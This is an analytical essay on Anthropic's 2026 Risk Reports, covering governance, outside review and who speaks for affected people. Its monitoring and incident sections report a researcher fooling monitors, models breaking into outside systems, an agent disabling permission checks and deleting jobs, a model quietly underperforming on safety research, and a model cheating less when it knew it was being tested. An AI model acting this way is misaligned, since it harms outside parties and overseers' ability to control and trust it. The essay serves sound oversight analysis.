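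*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an objection by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had created a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. California requires a developer to follow its published framework, so the attorney general could probably enforce a promise in the compliance framework more easily than one in the main policy, which is voluntary.

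SB 53 does, however, forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Deliberate deception in a Risk Report could therefore be illegal, but an honest rating that turned out to be wrong probably wouldn't be.

Regulators have limited power over models that stay inside the company. California's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks these models pose, but it can't order a developer to switch one off. The EU's rules mainly cover models that a company places on the European market, so they may not apply to one that only its own researchers use. The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three authorities, but those powers may not extend to a model like Model 2.

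### What should lie beyond the company's control

Anthropic's ideals are close to Ulrich and Reynolds's view that some conditions of success should be outside the decision maker's control. Anthropic writes in its policy that, ideally, third parties would govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. One goal in its Public Benefit Report is for regulators to enforce safe practices everywhere. For models that could automate research, the policy also recommends controls to stop a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on use.

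By these standards, Amodei and the officer shouldn't have the last word. Anthropic would say, correctly, that it can't create a regulator by itself. In the 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, separates outcomes the company controls directly from those that need partners and governments.

But the developer could give up control of some conditions. It could let outside reviewers publish without a veto and wait for their comments before approving a Risk Report. The policy already mentions the possibility of requiring a complete outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

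Other powers should stay with Anthropic. If reviewers also chose the training methods, they would be judging their own work, and the company could blame them for a bad result. In an emergency, the people running a model need to be able to shut it down without waiting for a committee.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines principles for legislation. Under these principles, frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

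These proposals would take several powers away from Anthropic. The government would also be able to stop a model, and it could do so before training, when the EU's power to recall a product is of no use. The waiting period would put a legal limit on part of the development schedule, which is now a resource Anthropic controls. Because the rules would bind every American frontier developer, they would weaken the argument that a company's caution only lets its domestic rivals take the lead.

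*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The rules might cost Anthropic less than they cost others, because a large company can often afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic already practises some of what it recommends.

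That is a reason to read any bill closely, but it doesn't show the proposals are bad. A company trying only to protect itself probably wouldn't ask for a government that could block its own training runs. Sacks also advises a president who has dismissed calls for AI regulation, so his objection doesn't imply that he wants a stricter regulator.

Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence for the charge. Calvin argued that it would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. In his reply to Calvin, he welcomed constant criticism of companies as large as Anthropic and argued that its costly safety measures outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

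The draft and the November principles could have opposite effects on accountability. The principles would give an outside body the power to stop Anthropic, while the draft, as Calvin describes it, would take some of that power from the states and leave the federal government rarely able to use its own. The burden of proof is therefore the detail to watch in the next bill. A regulator that must prove a training run dangerous before blocking it will seldom act, because the developer has most of the evidence.

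Others think a company in this race shouldn't have so much influence over its own regulation. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Some politicians want to ban superintelligence. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for regulation to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist.

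Public control has risks too. A government could block a model to punish a company it dislikes, or approve one because it wants a military advantage. The bystander needs a regulator that Anthropic can't overrule but a court can, and that has to give reasons for its decisions.

### Where the answers differ

| Question | Is | Ought, by Anthropic's stated aims | Ought, by its critics or the bystander |
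|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes to the policy | Third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers | A public authority that can stop training as well as release, under rules the industry didn't write |
| Resources | Training, access, release dates, safeguards and, with the board, the thresholds | Training and safeguards, within limits that bind the whole industry | Training and safeguards, with a duty to slow down even if rivals don't |
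| Decision environment | Rivals, customers and laws that mostly require disclosure | The same, with enforceable safety standards for everyone | The same, plus reviewers the company can't veto and state laws it can't have removed |

Anthropic could narrow the gap on the decision maker without waiting for Congress, for example by requiring the Trust's approval for any change that loosens a threshold. The founders and employees might still be able to overrule the trustees, but they would have to do so openly. Loosening a threshold is rarely urgent, so the delay would do the company little harm.

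On resources, the disagreement about pace is partly factual. Anthropic could publish its best estimate of its lead and of how long it could pause before losing it. Publishing these estimates would help rivals, but the company could instead share them in confidence with the Trust and an outside reviewer.

The gap in the decision environment is the hardest for Anthropic to close, because a check that the company designs and can withdraw is still one of its resources. For example, the Trust has a right to demand a review, but Anthropic added that right to the policy in April, and the board could remove it after merely consulting the Trust.

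## Whose knowledge counts and what is taken as assurance

Even a reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't overrule would need the right knowledge and access to the evidence. Most of the knowledge behind the Risk Report comes from the company's own researchers, who train the models, run many of the tests and write the argument. They know the systems best, but if they share a mistaken belief about the models, comments from their colleagues may not reveal it.

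### The reviewers and their access

Several other people, and one AI model, have checked parts of the argument in the February or August edition or in related documents.

| Reviewer | Relation to Anthropic | What the reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-Testing Team | Employees | The redacted passages of an April risk update |
| METR, on February's automated R&D chapter | Separate organisation, though Anthropic could veto publication | A confidential supplement, the questions in a staff survey, and answers from staff |
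| A METR researcher who tested the monitoring software | Separate organisation, but worked inside the company for three weeks | Internal systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards off |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One of the models under assessment | Internal chat channels, documents and code |

For the April update, Anthropic asked its reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Employees can tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing, but the public has to trust what they say.

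The timing of a review matters as well as access. The company's first attempt at such a document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), came out with an internal review by two named employees and an independent one by METR. But METR's review of the February 2026 chapter on automated R&D wasn't ready until late April, so the first readers of that edition didn't have it.

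The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. This conclusion is reassuring as long as the monitors can cover a model's planning.

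The UK institute's evidence arrived too late for Anthropic to use properly. In late July, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several companies' models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that a model acted against real targets on the internet in ten runs, and that 17 of the 19 separate actions came from Mythos 5. Anthropic hadn't read the transcripts when it published. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists this as a caveat to the claim that known misalignment would do little catastrophic harm.

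Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 itself whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew, and the model finished its review in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the review opened by declaring a conflict of interest and called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful. It also contained three criticisms: one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fully addressing them.

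The praise in this review is weak evidence because the reviewer, Mythos 5, is one of the models the safety argument covers. If the argument is wrong about those models, it is wrong about the reviewer too. The criticisms are more useful because people can check them against the record. Mythos 5 had wide access to that record, but a human reviewer with the same access could have published the same criticisms without the conflict of interest.

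### What METR found in February's argument

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show whether this was true, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

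METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. It rated each main claim on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed.

The survey did badly, partly because the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would therefore have given the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table was about abilities "we don't expect to see". Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people are good at judging how AI affects their work.

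Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then chose "unlikely". The fifth never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research serves as an early warning for other dangerous fields.

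METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the February edition was inadequate, and that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. METR still agreed with the rating, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and because nobody had credibly reported otherwise after months of public use. So the rating was probably right, but for reasons Anthropic hadn't given. The second reason doesn't apply to Model 2, because the public has never used it.

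METR also wrote an updated review, assuming Anthropic would make two corrections, one about the employee who hadn't answered and one adding the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These would fix the miscount, which METR had rated a significant issue, but not the survey's design or the gap in the argument. The August edition comes closer to addressing METR's criticism because it also considers whether AI has doubled the pace of progress and looks at other fields of research.

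### When tests stop registering gains

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer measure further improvement. Suppose one model solves 49 of 50 tasks and its successor solves all 50. The successor may be slightly or far better, but no one can tell which from the score. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is good evidence that the model lacks it, and a high score removes that assurance without proving that the model is dangerous.

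Anthropic acknowledged the problem in February, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One remedy is a harder test, and the August edition introduced CoBench, the set of solved internal problems on which Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic left out problems Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which gives newer models room to improve.

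Later models may soon close the gap between Model 2's score and the 85 per cent that Anthropic associates with replacing its researchers. Model 2 scored eight points higher than Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8 per cent, and three more gains of that size would take a later model past 85 per cent. That threshold is also Anthropic's own estimate. A model could reach it and still be poor at choosing what to study, or score below it and still speed up research a great deal.

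Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, less than Mythos Preview, even though leaving out Mythos Preview's easiest problems should have favoured the newer model. Either Mythos 5 is worse at this kind of work, or a difference of a few points means little. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress and suspects is an underestimate. The two measures differ considerably on how big a step Model 2 was.

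Once tests saturate, the conclusion depends more on judgement, so it matters more whose judgement it is. Outside testing can help. In a later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with a low risk from automated R&D.

### Kinds of knowledge that carry the conclusion

The safety argument about misalignment depends heavily on experience with earlier models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sums up much of the reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This reasoning can be sound, depending on how likely the evidence was to turn up if the models were misaligned.

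Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault. If the tests would reveal such a fault nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1 per cent. If they would reveal it only three times out of ten, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that its tests had found nothing.

Anthropic has evidence that a test can miss a fault because the model recognises that it is being tested. Its researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any available means. On one set of coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating. They had deliberately trained this model to behave badly, so the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's ordinary models behave this way, but it is a reason not to assume that tests work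 nine times out of ten.

The weapons chapter needs a different kind of knowledge. Anthropic has biologists try to get dangerous help from its models, and runs trials comparing what people can do with and without them. These are good ways to study a model's abilities, but Anthropic also estimates how people would behave. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's estimates for new kinds of weapon: a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not.

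Multiplying these figures together for ten such groups gives a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. Historians of weapons programmes may know more about this than AI researchers, and public health specialists could say how quickly a country would notice an outbreak and how many people its hospitals could treat. The February edition's two weapons chapters are organised around the models' abilities and the company's safeguards, and have no section on the history of weapons programmes or the public health response.

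In August, Anthropic looked beyond its own field and interviewed people about whether AI was speeding up work in areas such as robotics and biotechnology. The 10 per cent estimate for robotics came from one person. Knowledge about labour is even scarcer, because the chapter on automated R&D covers shifts in power and loss of control but not disruption to jobs.

A list of experts based on qualifications would leave out people who have useful knowledge but no title. Anthropic learned from a tip from outside the company that contractors had got hold of a key to restricted models. The organisations that its models broke into could probably describe how they noticed, if they did, and what the damage cost to repair.

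### What would show an assurance to be false

For question 9, the table lists Anthropic's main assurances about risk and the kind of event that would show each one to be false.

| Assurance | What would show it to be false | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models had no severe, widespread misalignment | Somebody finds such a fault in an older model that passed its tests | No such fault reported, but Anthropic discovered late that several models had trained on data it meant to exclude |
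| Models can't yet replace researchers | A model well below 85 per cent on CoBench does most of the research | Research is significantly faster, but less than twice as fast by Anthropic's estimate |
| Written reasoning reveals a model's plans | A model acts on aims that its written reasoning never mentions | No rise in unfaithful reasoning found, but training errors made one model harder to monitor |
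| Monitors catch harmful behaviour | Somebody discovers a serious act by other means | This has happened more than once |
| Filters block help with weapons | Dangerous requests reach a model unblocked | One group of users had no filters for eleven months |

The written reasoning in the third row is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training also rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of the calculation of rewards, but it leaked in during 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. More than once, the company believed it had closed almost all such leaks and then found others.

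Monitoring matters most to the claim that somebody would notice a harmful plan at least once. According to the cybersecurity blogger, Anthropic's more thorough monitor checks 25 per cent of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. The incidents behind the higher misalignment rating were in the second category. If the monitor picks steps independently at 0.2 per cent, the chance that it checks at least one step is about 10 per cent for a 50-step plan and 63 per cent for a 500-step plan. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore much stronger for long plans than for short ones, and stronger where coverage is high.

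A checked step reaches a human reader only if the monitor flags it as suspicious and a second stage, which removes false alarms, does not discard it. Mowshowitz reports that this second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases threw out most of the real problems. People then read about 50 records a week.

One agent escaped all of this because an employee had started it from an account that Anthropic didn't log. It launched other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The missing jobs revealed the incident. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

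All these assurances concern risk. Nothing comparable supports the other half of the claim, that the benefits justify continuing.

### Eleven months without filters

The filters are separate AI programs, called classifiers, that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The Next Web, the cybersecurity blogger and Mowshowitz all report the August edition's figures of roughly 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges.

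The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anyone looking for alerts from these platforms would have found none, whatever the contractors were asking. HomeSound's developers made a similar mistake when they took fewer distress calls as a good sign.

Anthropic has since explained that in February, while the gap was still open, it hadn't considered that risk could arise on the feedback platforms. The filters may have worked well everywhere they ran, so better filters would not have solved the problem. Somebody needed to ask which traffic didn't go through them, or to send a known dangerous request along each route every week and check that the system blocked and recorded it.

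Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old conversations, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses.

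This is real evidence, and Anthropic may well be right that the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public. But reading the flagged transcripts can't show how many dangerous ones Sonnet 5 missed. To estimate that, staff would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, or measure how many of the known red-teaming attempts it had caught. Neither The Next Web nor the blogger mentions such a check.

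The red-teaming group deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired an attacker, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only about 8 per cent of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, so they would probably have missed a single bad one.

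Anthropic is also reassured that most of the conversations were short, because it thinks serious help with a weapon would require repeated contact over weeks. Mowshowitz replies that an attacker might be stuck on one specific problem, which a single answer could solve. The totals also weaken Anthropic's argument, because they work out to an average of 2,660 exchanges per person. Short conversations therefore don't mean that people had little contact with the models, although much of that contact was probably routine.

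The company corrected February's rating and, sensibly, now considers it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist without its knowledge.

### What candour can prove

Anthropic invited this kind of criticism when it disclosed the filter gap, which is good evidence that the Risk Report tries to be honest. The disclosure makes the report's other statements more believable, including reassuring ones that outsiders can't check. A reader who counted every admission only against the company would give its competitors a reason not to make admissions of their own.

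However, honest people can report only what they have found. The February edition may have been written just as honestly, but it was wrong about the filters because nobody had looked in the right place. Candour is therefore much better evidence that Anthropic isn't lying about its safeguards than that the safeguards work.

Mowshowitz considers the disclosures modestly good news if they are representative. He would consider them bad news if Anthropic kept back the worst incidents, or if these are a small fraction of the total. Anthropic redacted one incident in full, which makes this hard to judge. Nobody can compare the company's record with its rivals' either, because a developer that reports no gaps may have good safeguards or may not have checked.

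An outsider who has read the redacted text can settle part of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four developers, states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the missing passages, but the assurance comes from someone other than the company that wanted them removed.

### Where knowledge and assurance fall short

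| Question | Is | Ought, by Anthropic's stated aims | Ought, by its critics or the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Mainly company staff, with outside reviews of some sections and a review by one of the models | Third parties judge whether the argument is adequate | Reviewers with full access and no veto over them, who report before anyone relies on the argument |
| Expertise | Tests of what models can do, experience with earlier models, and staff opinion | Evidence that is less subjective than staff opinion | The same, plus public health, labour, and what contractors and injured organisations know |
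| Guarantor | Tests, monitors and filters, some of which have failed unnoticed | Safeguards that work, with failures disclosed so that others can look for the same gaps | Assurances that outsiders regularly try to break, with a stated result that would raise the risk level |

The main gap in the use of experts is that outsiders are brought in late and have access to less than Mythos 5 had in its 24-minute review. Anthropic could give a human reviewer the same access, under a confidentiality agreement, while the text is still a draft.

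METR has already suggested cheap improvements to the surveys, including more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option for people who think the chance is below 1 per cent. It also recommended tracking figures that might give early signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently researchers use computing power. Adding a public health specialist would cost little more, but the specialist would need to be free to question the weapons estimates as well as supply facts for them.

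The guarantor gap is the most serious because the failures were silent. Anthropic can't promise that no other setting has switched off a safeguard somewhere, but it could publish how often it tests each safeguard on every route to its models and how many of those tests fail. A long run of passes would then be some evidence that the safeguards work, provided the testers sometimes planted a failure to check that someone noticed.

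## Who is affected and who speaks for them

If one of Anthropic's safeguards failed unnoticed and a catastrophe followed, most of the people hurt would have had no part in the company's work. Ulrich's last three questions are about who speaks for these people, whether they can reject the company's idea of what is good for them, and how anyone could reconcile that idea with other views.

Ulrich and Reynolds suggest looking for people who are affected by a plan but not involved in it, people who are concerned about it but not directly affected, and people who normally have no voice. For a frontier AI developer, this search soon extends to most of the world's population.

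### Who could be hurt

A pandemic could reach almost anyone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a new biological weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. It also says that even a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. This estimate shows why a small probability matters, but a total in dollars can hide who suffers, because a bank that closes for a month may add more to it than a village that loses its harvest.

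Future generations have even less of a voice, because they cannot comment on a draft. They would also live longest with the worst outcome Anthropic describes for automated research, in which humanity loses control of civilisation entirely.

Some outsiders have already been affected. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models entered the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. Representative Casar asked whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned the company that such an incident could happen. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

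Workers are a harder case because Anthropic's own people disagree about them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and the company's economist, Peter McCrory, both think early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI are the most vulnerable group at present. They disagree about whether this is a sign of a coming catastrophe or a normal adjustment in a healthy labour market. The risk levels leave out job losses altogether, which is easier to defend if the adjustment is normal, as McCrory thinks.

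Anthropic does have proposals for workers, in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026). It started with the United States because it is based in San Francisco and Americans use Claude more than people in any other country do. Anthropic accepts that the right policies elsewhere will depend on each country's labour law and social contract, and on where companies develop the models. Starting at home is sensible for an American company, but an employer in Manila can replace staff with Claude long before there are proposals for the Philippines.

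### Non-human interests

Ulrich and Reynolds ask who "or what" a plan might harm and give non-human nature as an example. Anthropic's threat models are about harm to human societies, although a new pathogen could also infect animals.

AI models might also have interests, if they can fare well or badly, which nobody has established. The August edition lists work on model welfare among the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier developer. The company therefore takes credit for studying the question without counting possible harm to the models among the drawbacks.

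One incident can be read in two ways, depending on where this boundary is drawn. Anthropic asked Claude to help find new kinds of training data that would make models misaligned, for a controlled experiment. Claude improved existing methods but didn't invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later while reading a notebook. Anthropic listed the episode among its safety process failures. To a safety researcher this is right, because a model that quietly holds back effort on safety research could be dangerous. Somebody who thinks models may have interests might see the refusal as the closest thing to an objection that Claude could make. The incident doesn't show which reading is correct, since ordinary training against harmful requests could produce the same behaviour. Mowshowitz suggests letting the model refuse openly, which would help on either reading.

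### The candidates for witness

In the fuller wording of the witness question, Ulrich asks whom the planners treat as a legitimate stakeholder and who argues for stakeholders who can't speak for themselves. Mowshowitz goes through the August edition section by section and describes nobody whose job is to argue for them. Several people and bodies might do it anyway, and the table shows who chose each of them and who could remove them.

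| Candidate | Who chose them | Who can remove them or replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees elect new ones | The trustees; shareholders can also amend the Trust's powers |
| Outside reviewers, such as METR | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Anthropic, which can select somebody else next time |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | British ministers |
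| Members of Congress | Voters in one state or district | The same voters |
| Campaign groups | Their founders | Their boards and, in practice, their funders |
| Staff who raise concerns | Anthropic, which hired them | Anthropic, subject to employment law and its policy against retaliation |

The candidates who can see the most depend on Anthropic for their position or their access, and those it can't dismiss mostly see what it chooses to show them. Casar, for example, is someone Anthropic can't dismiss. He sent his questions on 10 August and received a reply dated 24 August, but his office still wanted to know whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three break-ins were the only ones. Being elected didn't get him the test records. He also represents a district in Texas, so a villager in Guyana would have to rely on his constituents having the same worries.

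The Trust's purpose comes closest to speaking for the people affected, because its job is to hold the company to a mission that is supposed to benefit humanity. But the people it has a duty to haven't given it a mandate. The trustees are like a planning official who sincerely considers residents' interests but whom no resident appointed. They may judge people's interests well, but anyone who thinks they haven't can't vote them out.

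METR and other reviewers have a different problem, since they fill Ulrich's role of expert. METR checks whether the evidence supports a risk level, and it could correctly conclude that a risk is low without asking whether the people exposed to it accept it. If a developer names its reviewers as witnesses too, the same body fills both the expert and witness roles, and nobody speaks for the people affected.

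Staff know far more than most outsiders. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adding channels for complaints and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But an engineer who believes that the Responsible Scaling Policy itself permits something unfair to people in other countries has no breach to report. An engineer who raised the objection anyway would be criticising the company that pays their salary and may have given them valuable shares.

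Campaign groups are free to raise such an objection. Ulrich and Reynolds would ask on what basis these groups speak for others, and many could point only to their arguments and supporters. That may be enough to start a debate, but not to accept a risk on anyone's behalf.

Nobody can hold a world election for a witness, and future generations couldn't vote in one, but there are partial solutions. Wales, for example, has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. This is weak representation, but the commissioner's whole job is to ask how a decision will affect people who aren't present when it's made.

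### What an affected person can do

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi reads the August edition and accepts every estimate in it, but objects that an American company has no right to expose her to even a low risk of catastrophe for benefits it has weighed itself. What can she do with that objection?

She has already used the most developed route, reading. Publication gives her far more information than she would otherwise have, though the redactions limit it. Mythos 5, the model that reviewed the draft, wrote of one fully redacted incident that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Even without redactions, the text would only inform her.

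She could send a comment, and comments occasionally lead to changes. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and in April the company clarified how it defined a doubling in the pace of AI progress and its freedom to pause development. It said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. On its voluntary commitments page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic welcomes feedback from "the AI community and policymakers", but she belongs to neither group. The July version of the policy has sections on redactions and external review but none on public comment.

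A member of the public who saw a dangerous incident could report it. Anthropic's February edition lists reporting mechanisms for external users among its safeguards, and California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither route is meant for objecting to the risk itself. A lawsuit would probably fail too, because American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and a member of the public has only a small share of a risk that everybody faces.

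Finally, she could refuse to use Claude. That would protect her from a bad answer about a medicine, but not from a pandemic.

By Ulrich's standard, she has some opportunities to express her views but almost no freedom from the company's premises. She can tell Anthropic that a risk level is wrong, and a careful reader might get it changed, but nobody has to answer her if she says that low risk isn't the right test.

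### Attempts to ask the public

AI developers have tried asking the public about some of their decisions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform. The participants were chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

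The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, turned the popular ones into a set of principles, and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. Anthropic later drew on this work to add a principle about disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

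So the public contributed something the company's own staff had missed, with no measurable loss of ability. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave. It found that they mostly agreed with its existing rules, and it adopted some of the changes they wanted but declined others.

Both exercises asked how a model should behave once it exists. Participants didn't decide whether to train a more powerful one, what level of catastrophic risk to accept, or who should bear it. In each case the company also chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. The public had a similarly limited role in the bypass example, where they could only choose between two heights of noise barrier, although participants in the AI exercises could at least make suggestions of their own. The experiments show that large numbers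 of ordinary people can give usable answers about AI, which weakens the excuse that such questions are too technical for them.

### The premise behind the Risk Report

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic explains its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others. The bet rests on a factual claim, that somebody will build such systems soon, and a comparative claim, that the world is safer if a cautious company is among the first.

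The August edition offers evidence for the comparative part. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its section on benefits, Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview and first used it in Project Glasswing, an effort to find security flaws in software. The company also held to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and supported state safety laws. The Next Web reports that Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. A less careful company with the same model might have sold it to everyone before doing this work.

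Another part of the same document complicates the factual premise. Anthropic describes several ways its work speeds up AI elsewhere. Other developers train their models on Claude's outputs or use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. Powerful AI may be coming regardless of what Anthropic does, but Anthropic is probably making it come sooner. The bet depends on how much sooner, and on what society could have done with the extra time.

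The premise also includes a view of who would be dangerous in the lead. Anthropic's example of how automated research could upset the balance of power is an authoritarian regime that builds a self-reinforcing lead over the rest of the world. Many people would share that fear, but somebody in a small country might be almost as worried about an American company, or the government that regulates it, having such a lead.

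### Two views that start elsewhere

Some people think nobody should build such systems yet. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It hasn't become law. In November the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that exists today. That month Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

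A supporter of the ban could accept that Anthropic is the most careful developer and still think it is doing something it shouldn't. Mowshowitz's view helps explain why. Anthropic treats dangerous goals in an AI model as a fault that might occur, whereas Mowshowitz expects misalignment by default if AI takes over AI research, so on his view a list of possible faults, none of which has been found, isn't very reassuring. He can still see both sides of the argument about whether Anthropic's work is worth the risk.

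The disagreement depends largely on whether a ban could work. If other countries ignored an American ban, it might only change who builds the first superintelligence. But if the major powers could agree to a ban and check on one another, superintelligence would not be "coming regardless", and a company that kept saying it was would be helping to bring it about.

Other critics think attention to future catastrophe distracts from present harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues (2023) made this case in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, pointing to the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were responding to a public call for a pause, so Anthropic can't satisfy all its critics with the same change. They mainly dispute the word "catastrophic",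 which excludes the harms they care about from the safety argument. Anthropic can answer that it deals with many of those harms in other documents. That reply is fair but incomplete, because the cost-benefit verdict is in this document and includes benefits unrelated to catastrophe.

### What two surveys add

*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, compares the company's staff with US adults and finds that the staff expect more from AI.

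The staff may well have the better forecast, since they use new models before anyone else. But people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work at an AI company, and the staff who answered may differ from colleagues who didn't. The comparison does suggest that the factual half of Anthropic's premise seems more obvious inside the company than outside it, so a writer there could easily leave it undefended.

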